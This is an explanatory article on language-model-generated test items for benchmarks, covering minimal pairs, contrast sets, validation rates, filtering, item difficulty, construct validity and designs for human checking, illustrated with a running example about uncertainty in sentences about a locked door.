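# Test sentences written by language models: how human validation limits what they can show

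## What are model-written test sentences, and why do people check them?

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from a very large body of text how to produce more of it. Researchers test what these models can do, and they call a test that many groups share a benchmark. For most of the field's history, people wrote the test questions. Now researchers often ask a strong language model to write them, have people check some of them, and report what share were right.

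An *item* is one unit of such a test: a sentence, a pair of sentences or a question. Each item has an *intended label*, the property or answer it is supposed to have. The *generator* is the language model that writes the items, and the *model under test* is the one whose performance researchers want to measure. The two can be the same model.

### A pair of sentences about a door

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model can tell how certain a speaker is. They have a language model write two sentences, "The door is locked" and "The door may be locked", with the intended labels "certain" and "uncertain". They then ask the model under test which speaker sounds less sure. The sentences form a *minimal pair* because they differ in one respect, which lets researchers trace a difference in the model's response to that change.

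A *contrast set*, or bundle, is a group of slightly different items with different correct answers. For example, a set could pair the question "Does the speaker claim to know whether the door is locked?" with three sentences. The answer is yes for "The door is locked", no for "The door may be locked", and yes for "The door may look locked, but it isn't". A model that answers no whenever a sentence contains "may" gets two of the three items right. Researchers who score by *consistency*, the share of contrast sets in which a model gets every item right, would give the model no credit for this set.

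The *validation rate* is the share of checked items that human judges accept as having the intended label, under a stated rule. If three judges read each of 200 pairs and a majority backs the label in 184 of them, the rate is 92%. If the researchers demanded all three votes, the same pairs would probably get a lower rate. (How far the judges agree with one another is a separate matter, which agreement statistics address.)

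What the judges are asked matters as much as the voting rule. In *OKBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a model write multiple-choice questions from the day's news. One panel of four doctoral students judged whether the questions were clear and unambiguous, and accepted 92% of them. In a second panel, four students each compared 25 answers marked as correct with the source articles, and none found an error. One could therefore accurately quote either 92% or 100% for this test, depending on which check one cites.

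### Three ways for an item to fail

The most obvious failure is a wrong label. For example, a generator might write "The door may be locked after nine o'clock" and label it uncertain, when most readers will take it as permission to lock the door, with no doubt on the speaker's part. Many English expressions are ambiguous in this way. In *Uncertainty Markers in Spoken Learner Discourse*, Huschová (2025) sorted by hand the uses of "I think" in 114 recorded discussions among Czech students of English. The phrase expressed uncertainty in 292 cases and introduced an opinion held without apparent doubt in 267. A generator that labelled every "I think" uncertain would be wrong on nearly half of these.

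Some test items have no correct label. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned up parts of fifteen older benchmarks for *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* Besides wrong answers, they found questions that contradicted themselves, had several plausible answers, or lacked the information needed to answer them. An *invalid item* is one whose intended label is wrong or that has no defensible answer. People write invalid items too. One crowd worker, apparently by swapping a single word, produced the question "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?"

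When people check test sentences one at a time, they can catch wrong labels. Such checks are best suited to this task because the judge needs only the sentence itself. Certainty is still hard to judge, however. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, cite experiments in which people used or understood "possible" to mean a probability anywhere from 17% to 89%.

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, found the same scatter on a larger scale. They had four models write answers at five levels of confidence, and asked five people to score each of 10,000 such sentences for confidence from 0 to 100. For each level, they calculated the average score among raters who had followed the instructions, and discarded every score more than one standard deviation from it. They kept a sentence only if at least three of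 its five scores remained, which left 1,622. Such a strict rule discards a lot of ordinary disagreement along with the mistakes, so the 16% of sentences that remained is not a validation rate. The rule also changed the mix of levels, leaving 988 sentences from the "moderate" level and 11 from the "completely uncertain" one. Judging which of two sentences about a door sounds surer is much easier than scoring either one, which is one reason to work with pairs.

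An item can also have the right label but contain an extra difference, meaning that its two sentences differ in something besides the property being tested. For example, "The door is locked" has four words and "The door may be locked" has five. If a generator writes a thousand pairs on this pattern, a model can identify the uncertain speaker every time by choosing the longer sentence. Topic can cause the same problem if the certain sentences are about doors and the uncertain ones are about the weather.

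Whether a check catches an extra difference between paired sentences depends on what the judge sees. Judges who read one sentence at a time can't catch it, but those who see both can spot a change of topic if the instructions ask about it. Finding that the uncertain sentence is longer in nearly all pairs requires comparing lengths across the whole set.

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, describe a case from a standard human-written dataset. The task, natural language inference, was to decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. A classifier trained only on the second sentences labelled 69% of the pairs correctly, compared with about a third for random guessing. The wording of the second sentences contained clues to the label, but a judge reading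 the pairs one by one could have approved nearly all of them.

The remaining failure is an untypical pair, in which the label is right and nothing else differs, but people seldom express the property that way. Among the 640 markers of uncertainty that Huschová counted in the student discussions, "may" occurred 6 times. Those speakers were learners, but native speakers do not rely heavily on modal verbs (may, might, could and so on) either. Kärkkäinen treats "I think" as the prototypical marker in *Epistemic Stance in English Conversation* (2003), and Huschová quotes the book's figures for native speech: 60.7% verbs such as "I think" and "I don't know", 18.8% adverbs such as "maybe", and 17.8% modal verbs.

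These figures are for spoken language. Ulmer and colleagues found that the frequency of such markers depends heavily on the kind of text, so the right mix for a test depends on the kind of language the researchers are studying. A judge who reads "The door may be locked" will rightly accept it. To find out that a test contains almost nothing but "may", researchers have to compare the whole test with a record of how people speak or write.

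The limits above apply to judges who look at items one at a time, and an expert who reads the whole set can do better. In *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark*, Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues (2026) had models draft questions about Kiswahili and English to test the language knowledge needed to teach children to read. A teaching expert reviewed all 150 Kiswahili drafts, dropped 12 and corrected 9. Most of the 12 repeated a point that another question covered, which a reader of scattered samples would probably have missed. A smaller share gave away the answer. Elsewhere in the review, experts removed questions that had more than one defensible answer or that tested a linguist's expertise rather than what teachers know.

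The pass rate depends on what counts as a failure. It was 92% of the candidates if only the dropped items count, and 86% if the corrected ones count too. Neither figure is quite a validation rate in the sense above, because an item dropped as a duplicate can still have a correct label. The experts also never saw most of the drafts, because an earlier step had removed items that were valid but too easy, including 217 of 377 in English that all ten trial models got right.

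### From templates to generators

Programs generated test sentences before language models did. For BLiMP, a benchmark of English grammar from 2020, Alex Warstadt and colleagues wrote templates that a program filled in from word lists. The program produced 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs, each pair with one acceptable and one unacceptable sentence. A template for the running example would be "The [thing] is [state]" against "The [thing] may be [state]". Templates give the researcher tight control over what differs within a pair, but the sentences are repetitive, and occasionally nonsensical ("The cloud is locked") if nobody has checked the word lists.

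Other researchers had people write the contrasts. Kaushik and colleagues paid crowd workers to edit existing texts as little as possible while changing the correct label. Given a sentence about students in a lecture hall, one worker changed "Students are indoors" to "Students are on the soccer field", which contradicts the lecture hall sentence. Three other workers then checked each inference pair, and the researchers discarded about 9% of that data. In 2020 Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed what they called contrast sets. They asked experts who knew a dataset well, often its creators, to edit its test items by hand in small ways that usually change the right answer.

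Language models were first used in this work to draft text. For the inference dataset *WANLI* (2022), GPT-3 wrote new examples, and crowd workers revised and evaluated them. By 2026, models were doing more of the work. In the pipeline of Lelièvre and colleagues, models read the curriculum documents, list the facts worth testing, draft the questions and do a first round of quality control. Human experts then do the final review.

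### Cost, speed and tests that wear out

Model-written test sentences are attractive because they cost much less than human-written ones. Kaushik and colleagues paid people 65 cents for each revision and 15 cents for each check, and their study cost $10,778. Li and colleagues got 2,350 news questions from a model for $4.21, or less than a fifth of a cent each, including screening by the same model for clarity.

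Harder items cost more. Each accepted item in *FinInteract* (2026), a test built on ambiguous questions about company filings, cost $0.31 in fees, mainly because only about one passage in nine could support a real ambiguity. That figure excludes the work of the people who spot-checked 10–20% of the accepted items.

The omission matters because human labour is now the expensive part. At 15 cents a judgement, three judgements on each of the 2,350 news questions would cost about $1,060, roughly 250 times as much as writing and screening them. Most researchers therefore check only a sample.

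Writing tests quickly matters because benchmarks become saturated, meaning that the best models all score near the ceiling and the differences between them are no larger than chance would produce. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. Keeping the test items secret did not seem to help, though only four of the 60 benchmarks had done so. They recommend refreshing benchmarks regularly, which generators can do quickly and cheaply. The pipeline behind *MMBench-Live* (2026), a benchmark of questions about images, produces an update in one to two hours for about $30, and people who checked samples found 96% of the answers correct. Fully machine-written benchmarks show low saturation so far, but Akhtar and colleagues point out that they are also new.

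### Why errors cost more in a test

Wrong labels are a bigger problem in a test than in training data. Labels that are 96% correct would often be good enough for training, because a model sees a great many examples, the few wrong labels tend to be outweighed by the right ones, and there are methods for learning from noisy labels. If the errors do harm the model, a good test will reveal it. But a test's labels are the standard of correctness, so a wrong one marks a right answer as wrong or rewards a mistake, and no later step corrects the error.

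In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across the test sets of ten widely used datasets. They also compared how 34 models ranked on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, before and after the labels were corrected. The ranking barely changed over the whole test, but it changed greatly on the photographs whose original label had been wrong and for which people had agreed on a better one. On those photographs, the model that ranked first by the original labels ranked 29th by the corrected ones, and the model that had ranked last ranked first. One explanation they offer is that the larger models had learned the systematic mistakes in the labels and so scored points for repeating them. Such errors are worse than random ones because they favour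 whichever model shares them.

Wrong labels also make real model failures easy to dismiss. When models reach about 95% on an old benchmark, people tend to blame the remaining 5% on bad questions and move on. Vendrow and colleagues cleaned fifteen benchmarks and found that, in most of them, faulty items accounted for more than half of the apparent model failures. But some failures were real, and on most of the cleaned tests none of the models they tried in early 2025 got everything right, even though many of the tasks were elementary.

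### Construct validity

Suppose researchers have done everything above properly. Their test has ten thousand pairs like the one about the door, judges accept 99% of the labels, and the sentences in each pair have the same length and topic. If a model scores 98%, the researchers can say that it distinguishes "is" from "may be". Whether they can also say that it understands how certain a speaker is depends on the test's *construct validity*, the degree to which it measures what it claims to measure.

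The term comes from psychology, where researchers have long measured things they can't observe directly, such as intelligence or anxiety, by inferring them from answers to test items. That inference needs support. For the door test, support might come from showing that the model does as well with "I think" and "I'd be surprised if", or that its score correlates with its results on other tests of the same ability. A high validation rate is one piece of evidence and can't replace the others.

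For the 2025 review *Measuring What Matters*, Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only about half of the benchmark papers addressed construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure.

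## How does a language model write contrastive items, and how do they compare with human-written ones?

Researchers usually split the writing of pairs into steps so that they can control and check each step, though a language model can write a thousand pairs from a single request. They specify a property, ask the model for a sentence, and ask for a small edit that changes the property. They repeat this until they have more pairs than they need. Then they filter the pairs with further model calls, remove duplicates, and give people a sample to review.

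### The first sentence

Whoever specifies the property has to settle the doubtful cases in advance. For the test about the door, they have to decide whether "The door should be locked" counts as uncertain. It can mean that the speaker expects the door to be locked, or that somebody ought to lock it. If the instructions leave this open, the test will probably contain sentences with each meaning.

Researchers can control what a language model writes by giving it templates. In *CxMP*, Oba and Sugawara (2026) tested whether models grasp the meaning that a grammatical pattern adds to the words in it. For instance, "He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma" implies that Emma is harder to help. They gave GPT-5 templates for nine such patterns and had it fill the gaps with suitable words, which produced sentences like "The nurse covered the patient with a coat". A fixed follow-up names the person who provided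 the coat, correctly in one version (the nurse) and wrongly in the other (the patient). The contrast therefore comes from the researchers' wording, and GPT-5 adds variety. They also swapped the two people in many of the sentences, which exposes a model that always picks the person named first.

The prompt asked for clear, simple, common language and told GPT-5 not to reuse words. Oba and Sugawara requested batches of 50 sentences with at least eight random seeds (numbers that start off the model's random choices, so the same request gives different text). They removed duplicates, discarded unacceptable sentences, and used a language model to confirm that each remaining sentence fitted its follow-up. That left about 300 sentences per pattern. They turned these into 43,000 test pairs by swapping names and using different kinds of name and two types of follow-up. Because the 43,000 pairs come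 from roughly 2,700 sentences, the size of the test is a little misleading.

### The edit

For a minimal pair without fixed follow-ups, the model also has to write the contrasting sentence. The usual prompt supplies the first sentence and asks for a version that changes only the property being tested. It is hard to change that property without changing anything else. Changing "The door is locked" to "I heard someone say the door might be locked" makes it less certain, but also adds a second speaker. A more cautious edit, such as "The door is locked, I see", may not change the certainty at all.

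Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, measured this trade-off in seven models. Each model predicted, for example, whether a person of a given age and education earned more than $50,000. The researchers then asked it to change the details so that its prediction would flip. With no limit on the size of the change, 97% of the edits to the income data flipped the prediction. When the prompt asked for the smallest change that would flip it, only 36% succeeded.

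The unrestricted edits were often crude. When asked to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, the model o3 described the largest house the data allowed in 46% of cases. The 36% figure does not apply to test sentences, because these models had to predict their own later answers, which is a different task from writing a sentence that people will read as uncertain. Still, the experiment shows that asking for minimal edits can reduce validity, so researchers who ask for them should check the labels again.

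When a language model edits ordinary text, it can also fail to make the intended change or change more than it needs to. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), a language model edited scientific papers to damage their reasoning, as a test for automatic reviewers. Human checkers found that 90.2% of the edits compromised the paper's soundness and that 79.4% were minimal. About a fifth therefore introduced extra differences, which a minimal pair is supposed to exclude. The edits were more diverse when one model call worked out what to change and another rewrote the text.

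Sometimes a test needs more than a small edit. If it changes a job applicant's level of education, the applicant's work history should probably change too, and a CV with only one line altered may look odd. LIBERTy, a framework from January 2026, handles such cases with "structural counterfactuals". Researchers write down which facts about a fictional case influence which others. They change one fact, work out the consequences for the rest, and have a language model write a new text from the result. The two texts may differ in many words, but the differences should all follow from the one change. This method suits questions about the total effect of a fact such as education. A small edit is better for the door test, which concerns a single word.

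### Filtering and sampling

After generating pairs with a language model, researchers discard those that seem to have failed. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026), a study of stereotypes in language models, gives exact thresholds for this step. Each stereotype in the data has an "alternate", which should contradict it, and a paraphrase, which should keep its meaning. For the stereotype "Librarians are quiet", an alternate might be "Librarians are loud". A model trained on natural language inference scored each pair for contradiction from 0 to 1. Because the score can depend on which sentence comes first, the researchers scored both orders and kept an alternate only if the lower score exceeded 0.8.

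A paraphrase had to pass two checks. The first was a similarity score of at least 0.7 from LaBSE, a program that turns sentences in many languages into lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. A contradictory pair such as "The door is locked" and "The door is not locked" could pass this check because the sentences share a topic and nearly all their words, so the second check required a contradiction score below 0.8 in both directions. This limit is generous, since a supposed paraphrase scoring 0.75 would still pass.

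Native speakers of each of the four languages in the study then judged 100 pairs of each kind. Eighty had passed the filter, ten had fallen short of a threshold, and ten were deliberate mismatches that any attentive reader should reject. Few pipelines include pairs that fell short, but it is a good idea because it lets researchers check whether the filter is throwing away good items.

Other pipelines try to repair failures before discarding them. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) used a smaller model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to write 150 starting sentences for each of five types of equivalence, and then 50 variants of each sentence. Ordinary code checked length, duplicates and variety of wording, and a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, audited the content. When a set of variants failed either check, the generator wrote another, and after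 repeated failures the pipeline replaced the starting sentence. At the end, the researchers looked at ten random examples of each type, a total of 50 examples for 37,500 variants, and found nothing wrong.

A loop like this produces items that the auditor accepts, so any mistake the auditor tends to overlook will survive every round. A filtered set can therefore still contain a noticeable share of bad items, which researchers can estimate by having people judge what the filter kept. In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026), two people separately judged samples from several datasets that a language model had filtered, and each accepted at least 88% of the items. Those items came from databases of facts rather than a generator, but the filtering step was the same.

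Some faults are unrelated to how well the generator understands the task. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes truncated outputs, which are texts that break off early, typically because the model reached the maximum length that the researchers set for its reply. In a contrastive test, truncation can also create a clue to the answer. If the uncertain sentences tend to be longer, more of them will be cut off, and a model could learn to recognise them by the missing full stop. Researchers can catch most such cases by running code that looks for unfinished sentences.

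Identical sentences are easy to remove. Near-duplicates are harder, because "The door may be locked" and "The gate may be locked" are different sentences that test almost the same thing. A strict similarity threshold removes such repetition, but it may also delete pairs whose sentences differ only in the word being tested. Comparing whole pairs with one another is therefore safer than comparing individual sentences.

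In the last step, Oba and Sugawara had three people choose the more plausible of two follow-ups for each of 896 items. A majority chose the intended one for 96.65% of the items. For the "conative", one of the nine patterns, the figure was only 67.86%, where guessing would have produced about 50%. An example of the conative is "She kicked at the ball", for which the intended answer is that it is unclear whether the kick landed. This pattern accounted for 56 of the 896 items but 18 of the 30 that failed. Anyone using this test can rely on most of the patterns, but should be wary of conclusions about the conative.

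It may be relevant that the conative was also the main exception when Oba and Sugawara compared ten models of increasing size from one family. Scores on most patterns rose with size, but scores on the conative did not. The scores alone can't show whether the models find this pattern especially difficult or the labels are too doubtful for better models to score higher.

### GPT-4-Turbo rebuilds two reading tests

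The obvious way to compare generated items with human ones is to have a model rebuild a test that people have already written. Alexander Gill, Abhilasha Ravichander and Ana Marasović did this in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (2025), using GPT-4-Turbo to write new versions of two reading comprehension tests that had taken crowd workers a great deal of effort to create.

The first was CondaQA, which tests whether a reader understands negation. Crowd workers had taken passages containing a negative expression and rewritten each in three ways, once keeping the meaning, once removing the negation, and once changing what was negated. The same question applies to all the versions, but its answer may differ between them. The second was DROP, whose questions require a reader to work with quantities in a passage, for example by counting, adding or comparing them.

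Changing what is negated is the hardest of the CondaQA edits to specify. To edit "The guard did not lock the front door, so the thieves walked in", a writer has to find the negative word, identify what it negates, make it negate something else, and then repair the rest of the passage. The result could be "The guard locked the front door but not the back, so the thieves walked in". Removing "not" would be far simpler, but that is a different kind of edit, and the passage would no longer explain how the thieves got in. Gill and colleagues used a multi-step prompt for this edit.

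For CondaQA, 72.8% of 114 generated questions were valid. For DROP, all 16 questions in a first check were valid, as were 88.7% of about 100 in a larger check. The difference between the DROP figures could easily be chance, since a sample of 16 would be entirely valid about one time in seven if the true rate were 88.7%. The lower CondaQA figure suggests that validity depends heavily on the phenomenon being tested, even when the generator stays the same.

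Gill and colleagues also recruited 16 researchers in natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle language. These experts often preferred the generated items to the human-written ones. Their judgements of validity differed from those of the author who had checked the items, so the percentages above should be treated as approximate. The experts might well build such a test themselves, and someone relying on their opinion alone could have concluded that nothing was lost by using generated items.

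However, models generally scored higher on the generated versions than on the originals. On DROP, for example, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 74.3 on a sample of the human-written test and 90.9 on the generated one. A model from Llama, Meta's family of open models, was an exception. The models also ranked differently on the two versions, so which version someone used could have changed which model they chose.

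Invalid items in the human-written original are a more likely cause of the gap than invalid items in the generated version. A wrong label usually lowers a good model's score, so errors in the generated version are unlikely to explain the gap unless the model makes the same mistakes. Vendrow and colleagues found when they cleaned older benchmarks that some of the apparent difficulty of a human-written test can come from errors. To find out how much, researchers would have to clean both versions to the same standard before comparing the scores.

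### Why valid items can be easy

An item's validity depends on whether its label is correct, and the label on "The door may be locked" is right or wrong no matter who takes the test. Difficulty depends on the test-takers, and researchers usually measure it as the share of a group that answers the item correctly. An item that every model answers correctly can still be valid, so a human judge who approves its label has no reason to object to it.

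A harder pair is "The door is locked" and "The door will be locked by now". Most people would hear the second sentence as a guess based on habit, though it has no word like "may". A judge would probably accept that it sounds less sure, so this pair would count as much towards a validation rate as the original one. But a model that relies only on words like "may", "might" and "perhaps" would pass the original pair and fail this one. A test made entirely of pairs like the original could have a validation rate of 100% and still fail to reveal this weakness.

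An item with a wrong label looks very hard, because good models rarely give the answer marked correct. To separate flawed items from hard ones, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBench*, had six models write test items and a panel of at least ten models answer them, with some models in both roles. They measured how many items each writer lost to quality checks and how well the remaining items distinguished strong models from weak ones. Psychologists call this second measure discrimination, the correlation between getting one item right and doing well on the others. Writers that lost more items tended to produce less discriminating ones, with a correlation of about -0.62. This is weak evidence because there were only six writers, but it fits Zheng and colleagues' explanation that many sets that look hard are merely ambiguous.

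Generated items tend to be easier partly because the people who wrote the originals were often trying to make them hard. When Dheeru Dua and colleagues built DROP in 2019, crowd workers could submit only questions that an existing reading program had failed to answer. Without a similar check, nothing pushes a generator toward hard items. It also tends to produce likely text, which other language models handle best.

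The way a generator receives its source material also matters. In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) tested systems that look up documents before answering a question. They had GPT-4o write 100 questions for each of four document collections and compared these with human-written questions. The systems consistently did worse on the human-written questions.

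The examples suggest that the difference comes from how specific the questions are. One person had asked how many state parks there are in Virginia, and the answer depends on the year. For the same collection, GPT-4o asked which award a named actor won at a named film festival in 2009, and a system can find the right document from the names alone. Real users' questions are often vaguer because they don't have the document in front of them. Van Elburg and colleagues deliberately did not filter the generated questions, so the difference must have arisen in the writing.

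Filtering can widen the gap by removing hard pairs along with mislabeled ones. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 pairs, of which 100 have wrong labels, 200 have right labels but are hard, and 700 are easy. A filter model answers every pair, and the pipeline discards any pair where the model's answer differs from the label. If the model disagrees with all the wrong labels and also gets half of the hard pairs wrong, 800 pairs remain. The share of valid pairs rises from 90% to 100%, but the share of hard pairs falls from 20% to 12.5%, which makes the test easier.

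An earlier system, SynthEval (2024), used disagreement in the opposite way. Raoyuan Zhao and colleagues had language models write sentences, then selected those on which a large language model and a smaller specialised model disagreed. People studied these sentences to identify what kinds of mistake the specialised model made, and wrote templates to test for them. Selecting for disagreement keeps the hard items but also the mislabelled ones, so it needs more human work per item.

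Researchers can also ask for hard items, but the models that write them are poor judges of difficulty. In *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments* (2025), GPT-4o wrote 385 programming problems when asked for hard ones, then rated 384 of them medium. It had applied a different standard to real problems from the "hard" category of a programming site, rating most of them easy.

Newer models are not obviously better at judging how hard a question is. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, had models sort 1,443 questions from a college admissions test into easy, medium and hard. The best of them, GPT-4.1, scored 0.578 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the known levels and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A much smaller model trained for the task scored 0.625. The more recent GPT-5.4 tended to rate questions as easier than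 they were, and was especially bad at identifying hard ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that as models become more capable, they tend to judge most questions easy. The known levels are based on difficulty for students, and a question that is hard for students may be easy for a model. But if a model can't recognise difficulty where there are good records of it, there is little reason to trust the "hard" label on items it writes itself.

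The panel results in BenchBench suggest the same. Zheng and colleagues asked for five levels of difficulty, from simple recall to multi-step reasoning. On the English computer science items that survived the checks, the panel's average success rate was between 85% and 91%, depending on which model wrote them. The items on medical images were somewhat harder, with average success rates of 77% to 89%. Rates this high leave limited room to tell good models apart.

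Generated items are sometimes harder for people. *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty* (2026) cites studies in which students sometimes scored lower on model-written questions, even though experts had reviewed those questions favourably. So experts can fail to notice that an item is hard, as well as that it is easy. The only dependable way to learn how hard an item is for a group is to have members of that group try it.

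### Newer generators

GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2023, and later models write valid items more often. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) compared eight models, each of which made 44 attempts at writing a question. A question counted as valid if it survived criticism from both the model that wrote it and other models. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 8 valid questions and GPT-4o wrote 37. GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale, all from late 2025, wrote a valid question on every attempt. Because the critics were also models, a question with a fault that they all missed would count as valid, but missed faults are unlikely to explain an improvement as large as 18% to 100%.

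The results of human checks also look better than they did for CondaQA. In BenchBench, two people examined a sample of generated items, and at least one of them found a fatal flaw in 5 of 146. The 96.65% for CxMP is higher than either large-sample figure from Gill and colleagues, but a fair comparison is impossible because the tasks were so different. GPT-5 only had to fill gaps in a template, and its human judges chose between two options, while GPT-4-Turbo had to rewrite whole passages and ask questions about them.

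Models that answer questions well do not always write them well. Among the models in BenchBench that did both, the correlation between the two abilities was only 0.37. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* found a stronger correlation of 0.69, with exceptions such as Llama 4 Maverick, which ranked notably higher at answering than at writing. The top model on a leaderboard will often write good items, but it is worth trying two or three models on a small batch first.

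Generated items may now also look better than human-written ones, at least to other models. For *CHIMERA* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro wrote problems in mathematics and physics, and two models ranked these against problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test written by human experts. Both judges gave the generated problems higher average scores for quality. Each judge came from the same company as one of the generators, which may have raised the scores (later sections discuss this kind of bias), but Gill's 16 researchers showed a similar preference. As their case illustrates, such a preference is poor evidence about difficulty, because a clearly worded question is pleasant to read and often easier to answer.

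Most of these results are for English. Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, checked samples from twelve benchmarks in Icelandic. In one, Gemini 1.5 Pro had written the questions from Wikipedia articles and nobody had corrected them. Fewer than half of the 250 sampled items were acceptable. One question was about the parents of a man who does not appear in the article, and the answer given was the parents of the woman the article is about. A set that GPT-4o had written and people had corrected was much better, but because a different model wrote it, the corrections may not explain the whole gap. Language errors also counted as flaws, though a model can often answer a badly phrased question correctly.

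The same audit shows why human work should not be treated as a fixed standard. Fluent human translators supposedly produced the Icelandic version of Belebele, a reading test. But in one item, where the correct answer was the country Turkey, the translation used the Icelandic word for the bird. Ingimundarson and colleagues suspect that the translators used machine translation. Another dataset, never intended as a benchmark, paired a question about the capital of Bolivia with a passage about Kim Jong Un. How well generated items compare with human ones depends a good deal on who produced the human items and how carefully they worked.

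### What a correlation with human-made tests establishes

Results from BenchMaker (2025), a system that uses language models to generate benchmarks, seem to contradict Gill and colleagues. Its developers reported a correlation of 0.953 between models' scores on its benchmarks and on human-made ones. That is close to the maximum of 1, at which the two sets of scores would fall exactly on a rising straight line, and it looks like strong evidence that the generated tests can replace the human ones.

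But the two findings are compatible, because a correlation doesn't measure difficulty. Suppose three models score 40, 60 and 80 on a human-written test and 85, 90 and 95 on a generated one. The correlation is exactly 1, even though the generated test is much easier and the gap between the best and worst models shrinks from 40 points to 10. For this reason, *EvalBuilder* (2026), a study of whether language models can build efficient benchmarks, measures agreement in ranking separately from the level and spread of the scores.

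A high correlation between two tests doesn't guarantee that they rank models the same way either. Suppose six models score 20, 40, 60, 80, 82 and 84 on the human-written test, and 70, 80, 88, 96, 95 and 94 on the generated one. The correlation is 0.99, but the order of the top three models is reversed. The correlation is high mostly because the weak models score far below the others on both tests. People who consult benchmarks usually want to choose between the best models, and a high overall correlation is least useful for that choice.

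How closely a generated test reproduces a human ranking also depends on which systems are compared. Van Elburg and colleagues first compared systems that used the same language model but looked up documents differently, for instance by retrieving different numbers of passages. The generated and human-written questions ranked these systems similarly on most measures. When the researchers kept the lookup the same and compared five language models, the rankings often disagreed and were partly reversed on some measures. Van Elburg and colleagues suggest that models differ in style as well as accuracy, and that GPT-4o's questions may favour certain styles, including its own. Each comparison included only four or five systems, so the exact figures mean little, but the contrast between the two experiments was clear. Agreement with reference rankings also varied sharply from one subject to another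 in BenchBench.

Two highly correlated tests may not measure the same thing. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. If benchmarks measured what their names suggest, two tests of reasoning should agree with each other more than either agrees with a test of knowledge. But for abilities such as these, tests named for different abilities often correlated about as strongly as tests named for the same ability, perhaps because a model that is better in general tends to do better on all of them.

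Some benchmarks correlated more strongly with tests of a different concept than with tests of their own. BBQ, a test of social bias, asks questions such as which of two people is strong when the text mentions only that they go to the gym together. The correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A model may choose the man because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other tests of bias. They also found that the scoring format (such as multiple choice or a free answer graded by a language model) predicted the correlation between two benchmarks better than the concept they were supposed to share did.

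A generated test with a correlation like BenchMaker's 0.953 can therefore probably sort models of very different ability into a rough order cheaply. To support the claim that it measures a particular ability, its developers would also need to report its correlation with tests of something else. For example, a correlation of 0.95 between scores on the door test and a human-written test of certainty would be impressive if the door test's correlation with an arithmetic test were 0.4, but would mean very little if that were also 0.95.

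## How do people check that an item has its intended property?

Correlations like these compare whole tests. To find out whether a particular pair has its intended property, researchers have to show it to people, and what they learn depends on the question they ask. For the pair "The door is locked" and "The door may be locked", they could use any of four designs:

- Forced choice: the judge sees both sentences, has to say which speaker sounds less sure, and can't abstain.
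- Rating: the judge sees one sentence and scores how sure the speaker sounds, for example from 1 to 7.
- Blind naming: the judge sees a sentence without its label and says what it expresses (certainty, uncertainty or something else).
- Approval: the judge sees the pair with its labels and says whether they are right.

### What each design can miss

Forced choice is common in tests of grammar. *Judgment Data*, Schütze and Sprouse's guide for linguists, recommends it for finding out whether two sentences differ at all, because people compare them directly and so notice small differences. But the answer doesn't show how acceptable either sentence is, since both may be fine or both may be odd.

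If people who must choose between two sentences nearly always pick the same one, that shows they prefer it, but it can't establish that the other is ungrammatical. In *BLiMP-RO*, a test of Romanian grammar (Popa, Feroiu and colleagues, 2026), 50 to 56 native speakers chose the more natural sentence in each of about 500 pairs written by linguists. In most pairs, one sentence was meant to be ungrammatical, and people chose the other one 96% of the time. In 20 pairs, both sentences were grammatical but one was expected to sound more natural, and people chose that one 97.1% of the time.

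Ratings place each sentence on a scale. For BLiMP-NL, a Dutch benchmark that *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) re-examines, native speakers rated single sentences from 1 to 7, and no rater saw both sentences of a pair. This keeps raters from working out the intended contrast, but also from noticing other differences between the two sentences. A small contrast can be lost because people use the scale differently; some never give a 7, for example. Researchers can partly correct for this by rescaling each person's ratings, though they still need more raters than they would for a direct comparison.

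Blind naming is the best way to catch a generator that has misunderstood the property. A judge who is free to say that "The door may be locked after nine o'clock" gives permission will probably say so. But people draw the line between categories in different places, as Schütze and Sprouse point out for yes-or-no judgements of grammar. One judge might call "The door should be locked" certain and another uncertain, although both would agree that "The door is locked" sounds surer. Blind naming can therefore reject pairs with a good contrast.

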